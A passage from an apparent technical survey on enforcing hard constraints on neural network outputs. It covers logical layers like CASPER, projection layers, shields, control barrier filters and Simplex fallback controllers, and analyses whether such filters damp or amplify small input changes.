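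Computing *Z* is the hard part because thirty yes-or-no outputs have more than a billion combinations. The method avoids listing them by first compiling the rules into a compact set of sums and products, but this can still take too long. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tested the layer on adding handwritten digits, with a limit of five seconds per training example. The layer handled sums of two digits but ran out of time with 16.

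### CASPER step by step

CASPER is a faster layer that also guarantees permitted answers. Take a single output with several possible values, of which the rules permit only some. The layer works as follows:

1. If the most probable value is permitted, it leaves the probabilities alone.
2. Otherwise, it picks the most probable of the permitted values. Call this value *t*.
3. It finds every other value whose probability is at least that of *t* minus a small margin ε.
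4. It sets *t* and all these values to nearly the same probability, with *t* ahead by ε, and keeps their total unchanged.

In an example from Konathala and colleagues, a shape is always yellow under the rules, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. With ε = 0.01, only the colour at 0.5 qualifies in step 3. Yellow's probability rises to (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405, and the colour that had 0.5 falls to 0.395. The third colour stays at 0.2, and the decision changes to yellow.

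These are the closest probabilities that put yellow ahead by 0.01, but the shortcut in step 3 sometimes changes the probabilities more than necessary. Suppose the first of four values is required and the probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.21, 0.09). Ignoring ε, the closest solution is (0.35, 0.35, 0.21, 0.09), while CASPER gives (0.303, 0.303, 0.303, 0.09). Konathala and colleagues prove that the shortcut always gives the same winning value as the closest solution. On sums of 256 digits, one pass through the training data took 62 seconds with the shortcut and 815 seconds with a general-purpose optimiser.

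Most rules connect several outputs, but CASPER handles the outputs one at a time, in an order the user chooses, so an early choice could leave a later output with no permitted value. Suppose yellow shapes must be circles and big shapes must be squares. If the layer selected "yellow" and then "big", no shape would be permitted. A compilation step before deployment prevents this by working backwards from the last output. Because a big yellow shape would have to be both a circle and a square, the step adds a rule that yellow shapes must be small. If no answer can satisfy the original rules, compilation reports this.

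The order in which the layer sets the attributes can affect the result. Suppose the network gives yellow 0.6 and red 0.4, big 0.9 and small 0.1, and square 0.8 and circle 0.2. If the order is colour, size, shape, the layer keeps "yellow" and must then choose "small" and "circle", replacing two high-probability values. If the order is shape, size, colour, it keeps "square" and "big" and changes only the colour, to red. Both results are permitted, but multiplying the network's probabilities gives 0.288 for the big red square and only 0.012 for the small yellow circle.

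Compilation can also require a lot of computation, which grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that a rule, original or derived, can tie to a single output. If each output has ten possible values, each additional earlier output can multiply the computation by ten.

### Valid paths and completed Sudokus

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where each square of terrain has a penalty for crossing it. The network receives a picture of the map and must output the path with the lowest total penalty from one corner to the opposite corner. A path is valid if its squares connect, it stays on the map and it ends at the goal.

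| | Valid, 12×12 map | Cheapest, 12×12 map | Valid, 30×30 map | Cheapest, 30×30 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Trained with CASPER, run without it | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER in training and in use | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the large map, every path is valid, but nearly 88% are not the cheapest. The rules determine only whether a path is valid, so finding the cheapest one depends on the network. The second row shows that training with the layer did not teach the network to follow the rules without it. In a different approach, the network predicts only the cost of each square, and a shortest-path program finds the route. Konathala and colleagues excluded such systems because those systems solve a different version of the task.

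The Sudoku test used 10,000 boards with handwritten digits. One network read the given digits, a second filled in the board, and CASPER enforced the rule against repeated digits in each row, column and box. After this step, 66.0% of boards were correct, compared with 25.2% for the best competing method. When an exact logic program then corrected the boards, the figures rose to 84.7% and 81.0%, so CASPER's benefit is much smaller in a system that ends with an exact solver.

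Methods that guarantee that the rules hold aren't always the most accurate. In adding two 100-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog, which doesn't provide this guarantee, got 28.0% right, while CASPER, which does, got 13.8%.

### Keeping numbers within limits

Some networks output quantities such as speeds or voltages. A projection layer moves a forbidden output to the nearest permitted one:

*y* = the point *z* in *C* that minimises ‖*z* − *y*_raw‖²

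where *C* is the set of permitted outputs. Suppose two motors share a power supply, so their settings must not be negative and must add up to at most 1. If the network outputs (0.9, 0.5), the total is 0.4 too high, and the nearest permitted point is (0.7, 0.3).

No simple formula gives the nearest permitted point when there are many limits. Πnet splits the limits into two groups that are each easy to satisfy and repeatedly corrects the output for one group and then the other. It requires the permitted set to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. The layer stops after a fixed number of rounds, so it satisfies equations exactly but inequalities only approximately.

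Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on optimisation problems with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. They accepted an answer if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and came within 5% of the best possible value. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of test problems. DC3, an earlier method that also corrects a network's output step by step, violated constraints by too much for practical use.

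*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that handles any number of linear limits, which may change with the input. For each combination of limits, the layer finds a point that meets them all exactly. It discards points that break another limit and chooses the remaining one closest to the raw output. The motor example has three limits and six combinations, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. A second trained network can slide a point along a boundary, such as from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), if that helps with the task.

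On a curve-fitting task, CAffNet's outputs stayed within all limits, and its average squared error was 0.0012, which is 73.33% lower than the 0.0045 for a network trained with a penalty. The size of this improvement is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues ran each method only five times, and the penalised network's error had a standard deviation of 0.0057. The absence of violations is more certain because it follows from a proof.

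Another option is mixing the network's output with one known to be safe. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante-Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) combines a network trained for accuracy with a second built so that its output always satisfies the linear limits. If the second network gives (0.2, 0.2) in the motor example, a mixture of 60% raw output and 40% safe output gives (0.62, 0.38), which sums to exactly 1. This method needs no optimisation when the system runs, but the result may be further from the raw output than a projection would be.

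### Either-or rules

A machine that vibrates dangerously at settings between 3 and 7 might have to run between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10. This permitted set is not convex. A layer that filled in the gap to make the set convex would accept a raw output of 4.5, which is in the dangerous range.

*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) avoids this by first recording how far the output moves, then filling in the gap. Moving 4.5 to 3 is a distance of 1.5, and moving it to 7 is a distance of 2.5. A mixture of 62.5% of the first option and 37.5% of the second would give 4.5 again, but its recorded distance is 1.875. Since 3 has a smaller recorded distance than any mixture, the layer outputs 3. At a raw output of exactly 5, both options and every mixture have a recorded distance of 2. The guarantee therefore requires an optimisation program that always returns one of the original options when there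 is a tie.

In a simulated cooling system with up to seven such rules active at once, the layer satisfied all of them on every test input, including inputs unlike those in training. It took 28.62 milliseconds per input, while the network alone took less than a millionth of a second. The number of combinations can double with each two-way rule, so 20 rules could produce about a million, although many are impossible or irrelevant.

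### Shields for acting systems

A machine that moves can take an action that breaks no rule now but makes an accident unavoidable later, so a shield has to account for the later effects of each action. A designer writes a model of how the machine and its surroundings can change, and a program works backwards from the forbidden situations to find every state from which no action can prevent one.

Suppose a car on a grid is 7 squares from a wall and moving 3 squares per step. Before each move, it can keep its speed or change it by one square per step.

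| Action | Squares moved | Gap left | Squares needed to stop | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | no |
| Stay at 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Slow to 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | yes |

Speeding up wouldn't hit the wall on this step, but the car could no longer stop in time.

A pre-shield gives the controller only the permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield replaces the controller's choice if it is forbidden. If "speed up" is forbidden but the network gives it the highest score, a pre-shield removes that option and the controller takes its next choice. A post-shield needs a rule for picking the replacement, which might be the gentlest change or the one that leaves the largest gap.

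*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations. In the grid example, a shield that receives the car's position one step late can permit only actions that are safe from every position the car might have reached since. The thesis also covers probabilistic shields, which suit partly random surroundings, such as a car park with pedestrians. It tests both types with simulated cars. All these shields depend on accurate information about the current state, so a camera network that estimates the gap wrongly can lead a shield to permit a dangerous action.

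### A barrier for a car approaching an obstacle

Real cars don't move in whole squares, and engineers often use control barrier functions for continuous motion. The designer writes a function *h* that is zero or more when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, limit how fast *h* may fall:

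rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that increases with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero. The condition lets a car approach an obstacle, but more and more slowly. Many earlier methods did not let *h* fall at all, which would stop a car from getting any closer even when it was far away.

The filter changes the network's command *u*₀ as little as possible. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper by that title, writes this as a small optimisation problem:

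minimise ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a parked lorry, and its controller sets the speed directly. Then *h* is the gap minus 2, and it falls at a rate equal to the speed *u*. If α(*h*) is 0.5*h*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.5*h*. When the network's speed is below this limit, it is the best solution. When it is above, the best solution is the limit itself. Hence

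*u* = the smaller of *u*₀ and 0.5*h*

At a gap of 20 metres, *h* is 18 and the limit is 9 metres per second. The filter lowers a command of 15 to 9 and leaves a command of 6 unchanged. If the car always drives at the limit, *h* shrinks to 6.6 metres after two seconds and 0.12 metres after ten, but never reaches zero.

In most cars, the pedals control acceleration, so the calculation needs a second stage. Let *v* be the speed and *a* the acceleration.

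1. The car stays safe if *k* = 0.5*h* − *v* never becomes negative.
2. Applying the barrier condition to *k*, with the same constant, gives −0.5*v* − *a* ≥ −0.5(0.5*h* − *v*).
3. Rearranging gives *a* ≤ 0.25*h* − *v*.

At *h* = 18 and a speed of 6, the acceleration can be at most −1.5 metres per second squared. If the network outputs +1, the filter replaces it with −1.5.

At *h* = 18 and a speed of 9, the filter requires braking at 4.5 or harder. If the road is wet and the brakes can deliver at most 4, no command satisfies both limits, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The barrier is stricter than the physics requires, since braking at 4 would stop the car in 9²/(2 × 4) = 10.1 metres, well within the 18 available.

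*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find such conflicts before deployment when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear. In the car example, the test amounts to checking whether the lowest acceleration the brakes allow is above the highest the filter allows. The paper also identifies conflicts that no choice of the last constant can remove. The car's conflict is one of these, because *k* is zero at this point and the constant in the second stage therefore has no effect. Limiting the car to 8 metres per second would resolve the conflict, because the filter would then never require braking harder than 4 metres per second squared.

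A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a controller that would always reach its target on its own may no longer do so with a filter attached. The car above would stop behind the lorry and stay there, even if its destination were just past the lorry.

Zhao and colleagues saw this in a simulated wheeled robot that had to pass three obstacles. When they added CAffNet's projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. With the projection included in training, it came close to its goal without breaking any safety limit. Its combined score for distance from the goal and control effort, where lower is better, was about twice that of a network trained with a penalty. The penalised network broke 2.6% of the limits and hit an obstacle, so its lower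 score is not a fair standard for the safe network. CASPER, by contrast, worked almost as well on the Warcraft maps when added after training. Each map requires only one answer, whereas changing a robot's action affects every later position.

### Falling back on a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the network altogether when the system gets close to danger. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple, trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

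The first application was balancing a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The monitor combines the angles and speeds into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. When the number reaches 1, the simple controller takes over. The network regains control only when the number drops below 0.1. Without this gap, the system might keep switching back and forth. After a hard push, the network made the pendulum unstable, and the simple controller restored its balance.

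The monitor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time. The network runs in a separate part of the computer, so a crash or an intrusion there shouldn't affect the monitor.

The second test used a rover in a corridor. The monitor measured distances with a laser scanner, limited the speed near obstacles, and ordered a stop when one was very close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another run, a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor capped the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course.

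The protection depends on the quality of the switching rule. A single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Predicting the next state would prevent this, but Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their tests. They used a simplified model to estimate the region from which the pendulum can recover. They found no errors when they varied the model's parameters by 5%, but they say this is not an absolute guarantee. For the rover, they set the safe distances by experiment and kept those at the sides small to avoid needless stops.

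### When the rules are wrong, incomplete or contradictory

| Filter | Guarantee | Cost in use | What people must write | If the requirements conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | none for a single output | none | rules and the penalty's weight | training finds a compromise |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | permitted answer | can be too slow with many outputs | logical rules | *Z* is zero, so the layer has no valid output |
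| CASPER | permitted answer | low, but compilation can be expensive | logical rules and an order | compilation reports it |
| Πnet | within convex limits, up to a small error | repeated corrections | convex limits | no guarantee |
| CAffNet | within linear limits | rises steeply with the number of limits | linear limits | no guarantee |
| DisjunctiveNet | satisfies either-or rules | 28.62 ms per input in one test | either-or rules with linear limits | the system skips the layer |
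| Shield | avoids forbidden states, if the model is right | usually low once computed | a model and the forbidden states | some states have no permitted action |
| Control barrier filter | stays safe, if the model is right and a solution exists | a small optimisation problem | equations of motion and *h* | no solution |
| Fallback controller | recovery, if the monitor switches in time | a monitor and a second controller | the simple controller and the switching rule | the designer must decide which has priority |

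A wrong rule can make a correct output wrong. In the CASPER example, if the shape's true colour is the one to which the network gave 0.5, the rule that all shapes are yellow causes an error. Rules that are only roughly true can also reduce accuracy. Pal and Li classified blood cells using rules such as "if these genes are active, the cell is probably one of these types". The rules improved accuracy when training data were scarce. With plenty of data, the network without a rule layer was the most accurate, although its outputs broke the rules more often.

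Incomplete rules are harder to notice because the filter works as designed. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan routes for groups of vehicles. The layer keeps each vehicle within its limits on position, speed and acceleration, but it has no rule against collisions between vehicles because that rule would not be convex. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only the specified limits, and that relying on it too much could be dangerous if those limits omit a hazard.

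A rule-based filter needs a fallback for inputs whose rules contradict each other. When the active rules for a blood cell could not all be true, Pal and Li let the network's answer through and excluded that cell when calculating how often the system followed the rules, so their figure of 100% applies only to cells whose rules were consistent. Letting the network's answer through may be reasonable for sorting cells, but a braking system needs a default that is safe without the filter.

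### Permitted outputs can still be wrong or unstable

A filter can make an answer consistent with a network's mistakes. When the task is to add up handwritten digits, the rule requires the total to equal the sum of the digits as the network read them. If the network reads a 3 as an 8, the total satisfies the rule but is 5 too high. Konathala and colleagues would expect a network with 99.5% accuracy on each digit to get a sum of 1,024 digits right with probability 0.995¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.6%, even if every total satisfies the rule.

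Satisfying a rule also doesn't guarantee that a decision is stable. A rule that exactly one lamp is lit permits both "red" and "green", so it doesn't stop the toy traffic-light classifier from flipping between them. Requiring the car to brake unless the green score leads by at least 0.5 would remove that flip, but it would only move the decision boundary, as adding the answer "uncertain" does. The whole system therefore needs its own analysis to determine whether a filter makes it more or less sensitive to small changes.

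## Whether a filter damps or amplifies a small change

Suppose a network gives slightly different outputs for two nearly identical inputs, and an output filter then processes both. The case for expecting the filter to bring them closer together runs as follows:

1. The filter moves each forbidden output to the nearest permitted one.
2. Moving two outputs in this way never takes them further apart.
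3. The same rules apply to both outputs.
4. If the final outputs are close together, the decision is the same.

Each of these statements holds for some systems and fails for others.

### Projection onto a convex set

If the permitted outputs form a fixed convex set and we measure distance in ℓ2, projection never moves two outputs further apart. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be two raw outputs, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their nearest permitted points. The dot below means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

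1. Take any permitted point *z*. Because the set is convex, every point on the line from *p*₁ to *z* is also permitted. If a short step along this line led closer to *y*₁, then *p*₁ would not be the nearest point. Hence (*y*₁ − *p*₁) · (*z* − *p*₁) ≤ 0.
2. Since *p*₂ is permitted, it can serve as *z*, which gives (*y*₁ − *p*₁) · (*p*₂ − *p*₁) ≤ 0. Swapping the two outputs gives (*y*₂ − *p*₂) · (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ≤ 0.
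3. Adding these and rearranging gives ‖*p*₂ − *p*₁‖² ≤ (*y*₂ − *y*₁) · (*p*₂ − *p*₁).
4. The right-hand side is at most ‖*y*₂ − *y*₁‖ times ‖*p*₂ − *p*₁‖. Dividing by ‖*p*₂ − *p*₁‖ leaves ‖*p*₂ − *p*₁‖ ≤ ‖*y*₂ − *y*₁‖.

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the same point, there is nothing to prove.

How much the filter damps a change depends on its direction. For the two motors that share a power supply, the projection moves (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3). If both raw settings rise by 0.1, the result is still (0.7, 0.3), so the filter removes the change completely. If the first rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, the result is (0.8, 0.2), so the whole change passes through.

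In ℓ∞ distance, the same kind of filter can amplify a small change. For example, if three motors share the supply and each has a raw setting of 0.6, the filter lowers each setting to 0.333. If the raw settings change to (0.7, 0.5, 0.5), the filter returns (0.467, 0.267, 0.267). The largest change in any setting grows from 0.1 to 0.133, a factor of 1.33. As the number of motors increases, this factor approaches 2.

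Computing the projection with a shortcut can also remove the guarantee. CASPER is a layer that adjusts probabilities until a permitted value wins. When the rules permit only one value, its exact version is a projection onto a convex set, but its faster version is not. For example, if the first of four values is required and the probabilities shift from (0.20, 0.50, 0.21, 0.09) to (0.21, 0.50, 0.20, 0.09), the exact projection lowers the third probability from 0.21 to 0.20. The shortcut lowers it from 0.303 to 0.20, according to the formula that Konathala and colleagues give. The first value wins in every case, so the larger change matters only to a component that uses the probabilities.

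Even an exact projection can make a decision less stable, because it can reduce the margin between the top scores as well as the distance between the original and perturbed scores. For example, a filter that caps every score at 1 is a projection onto a convex set. It turns scores of 3.0 and 1.2 into 1 and 1, so a clear decision becomes a tie.

### Either-or rules

A filter that moves each output to the nearest permitted value can amplify a small change if the permitted set isn't convex. For example, if an output must be at most −1 or at least 1, the filter moves −0.01 to −1 and 0.01 to 1, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 2. Outputs on opposite sides of 0 end up at least 2 apart however close they were, so this filter, like a classifier's decision, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

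No filter that leaves permitted values unchanged can avoid the jump. As the raw value rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the filter's output must start at −1 and end at 1 without taking any value in between, so it has to jump somewhere. The designer can choose only where the jump occurs. For the machine that vibrates dangerously between 3 and 7, the nearest-value rule puts the jump at 5, so raw settings of 4.99 and 5.01 become 3 and 7.

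Everywhere else in the gap, this filter damps small changes completely. For example, raw settings of 3.5 and 4.5 both become 3. If the network's outputs rarely fall near 5, the filter could make the machine steadier on average and still be very sensitive in the worst case.

Obstacles can also amplify a small change in a robot's route. If a planner proposes a point just left of a pillar's centre, the filter moves it to the nearest free point, which is on the left side. It moves a point just right of centre to the right side. Both positions are safe, but the small change in the proposal will cause a large change in anything that depends on the robot's position.

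### The margin among permitted classes

A common filter for classification discards the forbidden classes and picks the highest-scoring class that remains, as CASPER does. The final decision then changes only if another permitted class overtakes the winner, so the relevant margin is the gap between the two highest permitted scores.

Forbidding the second class can raise or lower this margin:

| Scores | Margin before | Margin after | Decision |
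|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.46, 0.06) | 0.02 | 0.42 | stays with the first class |
| (0.26, 0.49, 0.25) | 0.23 | 0.01 | moves to the first class |
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.05 | 0.25 | moves to the first class |

If the network's top class is permitted, the rule can only remove other classes, so the margin stays the same or grows. The margin can shrink only when the rule excludes the top class. The class that replaces it was at best the network's second choice, and its lead over the next permitted class may be small.

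With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, so it rises from 0.014 to 0.30 in the first row and falls from 0.16 to 0.007 in the second. The loss in the second row could be hard to see in an average over all inputs, because overrides may be rare.

The margin has to come from the original scores, because the filter's output can be misleading. In the CASPER example where every shape must be yellow, no change to the input can alter the decision, since yellow is the only permitted colour. The layer still reduces the gap between the top two colours from 0.2 to 0.01. This small gap doesn't mean the decision is fragile, because 0.01 is the lead that the layer gives to its chosen value.

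Rescaling is misleading in the other direction, because it makes the decision look more stable than it is. In the second row of the table, dividing the permitted scores by their sum turns 0.26 and 0.25 into 0.51 and 0.49. The gap about doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02, but the change in the original scores needed to close it stays the same.

### Rules that depend on the input

So far the same rules have applied to both inputs. Many rules depend on a condition, however, and a network often has to determine whether it holds, so a small change to the input can alter which rule applies. Suppose a car's software reads a speed-limit sign and caps the network's proposed speed at that limit. Each fixed cap is a convex limit and cannot amplify a change in the proposed speed. But if a small change to the picture flips the reading from 80 to 50 km/h, a proposed speed of 78 km/h drops to 50, even though the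 proposal hasn't changed.

The total change in the output is at most the sum of two parts:

- the change in the raw output
- the distance between the results of applying the old rule and the new rule to the same raw output

In the sign example, the first part is 0 and the second is 28. If the cap instead changed smoothly with the distance to the car ahead, the second part would be small for a small input change.

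Rules can also make a system more stable, perhaps most simply by treating several classes alike, so that a flip among those classes doesn't change the decision. For example, if a car must brake for both red and amber lights, a flip between red and amber doesn't affect braking.

### Chains of flips

When rules connect several outputs and a layer such as CASPER sets them one at a time, flipping one output can flip others. In the earlier example, yellow shapes must be circles, big shapes must be squares, and the only colours are yellow and red. The network gives yellow 0.51 and red 0.49, big 0.9 and small 0.1, and square 0.8 and circle 0.2.

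If the layer sets the colour first, it outputs yellow, which forces "small" and "circle". If yellow's score then falls to 0.49 and red's rises to 0.51, the layer outputs red, which permits "big" and "square". All three outputs change, even though the network's scores for size and shape stay the same and neither was close to a tie.

If the layer sets the shape first, it selects "square" and then "big", which leaves red as the only colour, so the small change in the colour scores has no effect.

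The chain is as stable as its least stable step. If a change is too small to flip the first output, the second output keeps the same permitted values. If the change is also too small to flip the second output among those values, the third keeps the same permitted values too, and so on. The smallest margin among permitted values is 0.02 when colour comes first and 0.6 when shape comes first. A designer could compare orders this way on typical inputs. Choosing the order separately for each input would be riskier, because a small change could then switch the order.

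Konathala and colleagues prove that the permitted values for later outputs depend on which values the layer chose earlier, not on their exact probabilities. An inaccurate probability from the shortcut therefore affects later outputs only if it flips a chosen value, so the inaccuracies do not build up from one output to the next.

In some tasks a long chain is unavoidable. The sum of 99,999 and 1 is 100,000, but if a network reads the 1 as a 0, it gets 99,999, which is wrong in every digit. Similarly, each square of a path on the Warcraft maps has to adjoin the one before, so a different first step can lead the rest of the path over different terrain.

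### When a control filter is continuous

A control barrier filter limits how fast a safety function *h* may fall, and this limit changes with the machine's state, such as its position and speed. Suppose the command *u* is a single number and *h* changes at the rate *a* + *bu*, where *a* and *b* depend on the state. If the network's command would make *h* fall too fast by *s*, the smallest correction to *u* is *s*/*b*.

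This division can cause large swings. With *s* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.001, the correction is 10. If a slight change of state turns *b* into −0.001, the correction becomes −10.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, prove that the filter is locally Lipschitz in the state under certain conditions. This means that near each state some finite constant limits how fast the command can change. The conditions are:

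- The equations of motion, the slope of *h* and the function that limits its fall are all locally Lipschitz.
- The command always affects how fast *h* changes, so *b* is never zero.
- The command itself has no upper or lower limit.
- There is only one safety limit. The designer may add a performance goal, such as a target speed, if the filter is free to relax it.

When the filter corrects a network's command, that command must also be locally Lipschitz in the state.

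The car approaching a parked lorry meets these conditions if the controller sets its speed directly. A 1-metre error in the measured gap changes the filter's speed cap by only 0.5 metres per second.

Xu and colleagues also examine disturbances that the equations leave out. In their simulation, a car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, on a road whose slope varies by up to 10%. The filter's equations don't include the slope. By their formula, the car can fall short of the required distance by at most 0.353 metres, and the simulated shortfall stayed just below this limit. Doubling the constant that governs how quickly the filter corrects a violation would halve the limit but require harder braking.

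Continuity matters for safety as well as comfort, because the standard proof that a barrier filter keeps a machine safe assumes that the command is Lipschitz continuous. If it isn't, the equations of motion may have no solution or more than one. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023) note in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* that some discontinuous controllers still keep a system within its limits, but this needs a separate proof.

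### How continuity fails

Mestres and colleagues give a simple example of a jump. The state is a position *x*, the command *u* is a velocity with a preferred value of 2, and the rule is *xu* ≤ 0, so a machine on either side of zero may not move further from it. At *x* = −0.001 the filter permits the velocity of 2, but at *x* = 0.001 it returns 0. The coefficient of *u* is *x*, which passes through zero and so violates the condition on *b*.

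In another of their examples, the filter's command grows without limit near the state (1, 0). The filter returns 0 at (1, 0), about −100 at (1, 0.1), and about −10,000 at (1, 0.01).

These two cases lack a command that satisfies every limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. When the condition holds, the results depend on whether the command is one number or several. The table applies when the limits and the cost vary smoothly.

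| Limits | How the filter's command varies with the state |
|---|---|
| One limit that the command always affects | locally Lipschitz |
| Several limits, room to spare, command is one number | locally Lipschitz |
| Several limits, room to spare, command is several numbers | continuous, but may have no Lipschitz constant |
| No room to spare at some state | can jump or grow without limit |

*Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) illustrates the third row with a filter that returns the shortest command (*u*₁, *u*₂) for which *u*₁ ≥ 1 and *u*₁ + *x*₁*u*₂ ≥ 1 + *x*₂. At the state (0.01, 0) it returns (1, 0). At (0.01, 0.00005) it returns (1, 0.005), so the command changes by 100 times as much as the state. This factor grows as *x*₁ approaches zero, because the boundaries of the two constraints become nearly parallel and a tiny shift in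 one moves their crossing point a long way.

The second row is encouraging for engineers because it means that a car whose only command is its acceleration can have several safety limits and still respond smoothly, as long as the limits leave some room. Mestres and colleagues describe a small optimisation problem that can check for this room at a given state before the filter runs.

### Reformulating the filter

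Agrawal and colleagues restore continuity by replacing the permitted set with a smaller, rounder one. The designer must supply a fallback command that satisfies all the limits at every state and is itself Lipschitz. The method then works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from the fallback command to the nearest limit.
2. Draw a ball of that radius around the fallback. Every command inside it satisfies all the limits.
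3. If the network's command is in the ball, use it. Otherwise, move from the fallback towards the network's command until reaching the edge of the ball.

The result is Lipschitz because a ball has no corners and its centre and radius vary smoothly with the state. A short formula also gives the result, so the system doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem as it runs.

In one example, the network always outputs (−2, 0), and the limits are *u*₁ ≤ 1 and *u*₁ + *xu*₂ ≥ 1 + *x*. The ordinary filter changes this output to about (0.99, −0.03) at *x* = −0.01 but to (1, 1) at *x* = 0.01. The new filter, with the fallback (1 − *x*², 1 + 2*x*), removes this jump, returning about (1.00, 0.98) and (1.00, 1.02) at the same two points.

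The reformulated filter's command is usually further from the network's proposal than the ordinary filter's. At *x* = −1, the ordinary filter stays within 1.41 of the proposal, while the reformulated one is 1.53 away. The reformulated filter may also change a command that was already permitted if that command lies outside the ball. Agrawal and colleagues propose a larger permitted region but have not proved that it keeps the result Lipschitz.

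A Lipschitz continuous filter can still amplify a small change. The paper's bound on the new filter's Lipschitz constant is the network's constant, plus twice the fallback's, plus the radius's. If all three were 1, the bound would be 4, which would allow a small change to grow up to fourfold.

Finding the fallback may be the hardest part. One general choice is the analytic centre, a point that balances the distances to all the limits, but it works only if the limits leave some room at every state. Where they leave none, as at *x* = 0 in the example above, the designer has to find a fallback by hand.

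### Smoothing over time

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, limit how fast the command changes. Their system passes the command through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation, and includes the resulting delay in the safety calculation. If a steering rate must stay between −5 and 5 and the relevant constant is 1, the rate can change by at most 10 per second.

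This guarantee limits how abruptly a command changes over time, but not how much commands differ between nearby states. Two cars in almost the same position can still receive commands that gradually diverge, though neither car will jerk suddenly. More smoothing also slows the response. The method has several constants to tune, and its proof assumes that some command always satisfies the safety, smoothness and actuator limits together.

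In a simulation of a wheeled robot passing a round obstacle, Liu and colleagues compared this method with simply penalising changes in the command. The penalty barely made the command smoother. When the robot started out heading 15 degrees off straight ahead, it entered a state under the penalty where no command met all its limits, whereas it reached the goal with their method.

Another option is to keep the filter inactive in normal operation. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) describes a filter that leaves the existing controller's commands unchanged within a chosen region, so it neither damps nor amplifies small changes there. It corrects commands in a band between this region and the edge of the safe set. A wider band makes the return to normal operation smoother but leaves less space in which the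 controller works undisturbed.

### Soft-radial projection

A projection layer sends many raw outputs to the same point on the boundary of the permitted set. This damps changes but also makes training harder, because adjusting the weights may have no effect on the final output. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) replaces the projection with a smooth map that gives every raw output its own permitted result.

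The designer picks an anchor point *c* inside a convex permitted set. For a raw output *y*, let *q* be *y* itself if it is permitted, and otherwise the point where the line from *c* to *y* leaves the set. The layer returns

*c* + *r* · (*q* − *c*)

where *r* grows towards 1 as *y* moves away from the anchor but never reaches it. Take a single output limited to the range from −1 to 1, with the anchor at 0 and *r* = (1 + *y*²)/(2 + *y*²):

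| Raw output | Nearest permitted value | Soft-radial result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 |

The layer changes outputs that were already permitted. It also can never return exactly 1, which is a drawback when the best answer lies on the boundary. If the network's raw outputs never exceed 3, the final output can't exceed 0.91.

The layer is little better than ordinary projection at reducing instability. Raw outputs of 2 and 3 now give different results, so the layer damps less than projection does. A steep choice of *r* can amplify small changes. With *r* = 1 − 0.9*e*^(−10*y*²), raw outputs of 0.30 and 0.31, which are 0.01 apart, end up 0.013 apart. Since the permitted set has to be convex, the method doesn't remove the jump caused by an either-or rule.

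### Hysteresis and abstention

Hysteresis means using one threshold to switch a decision and a different one to switch it back. Nesti and colleagues built a pendulum monitor that switches between its two controllers this way.

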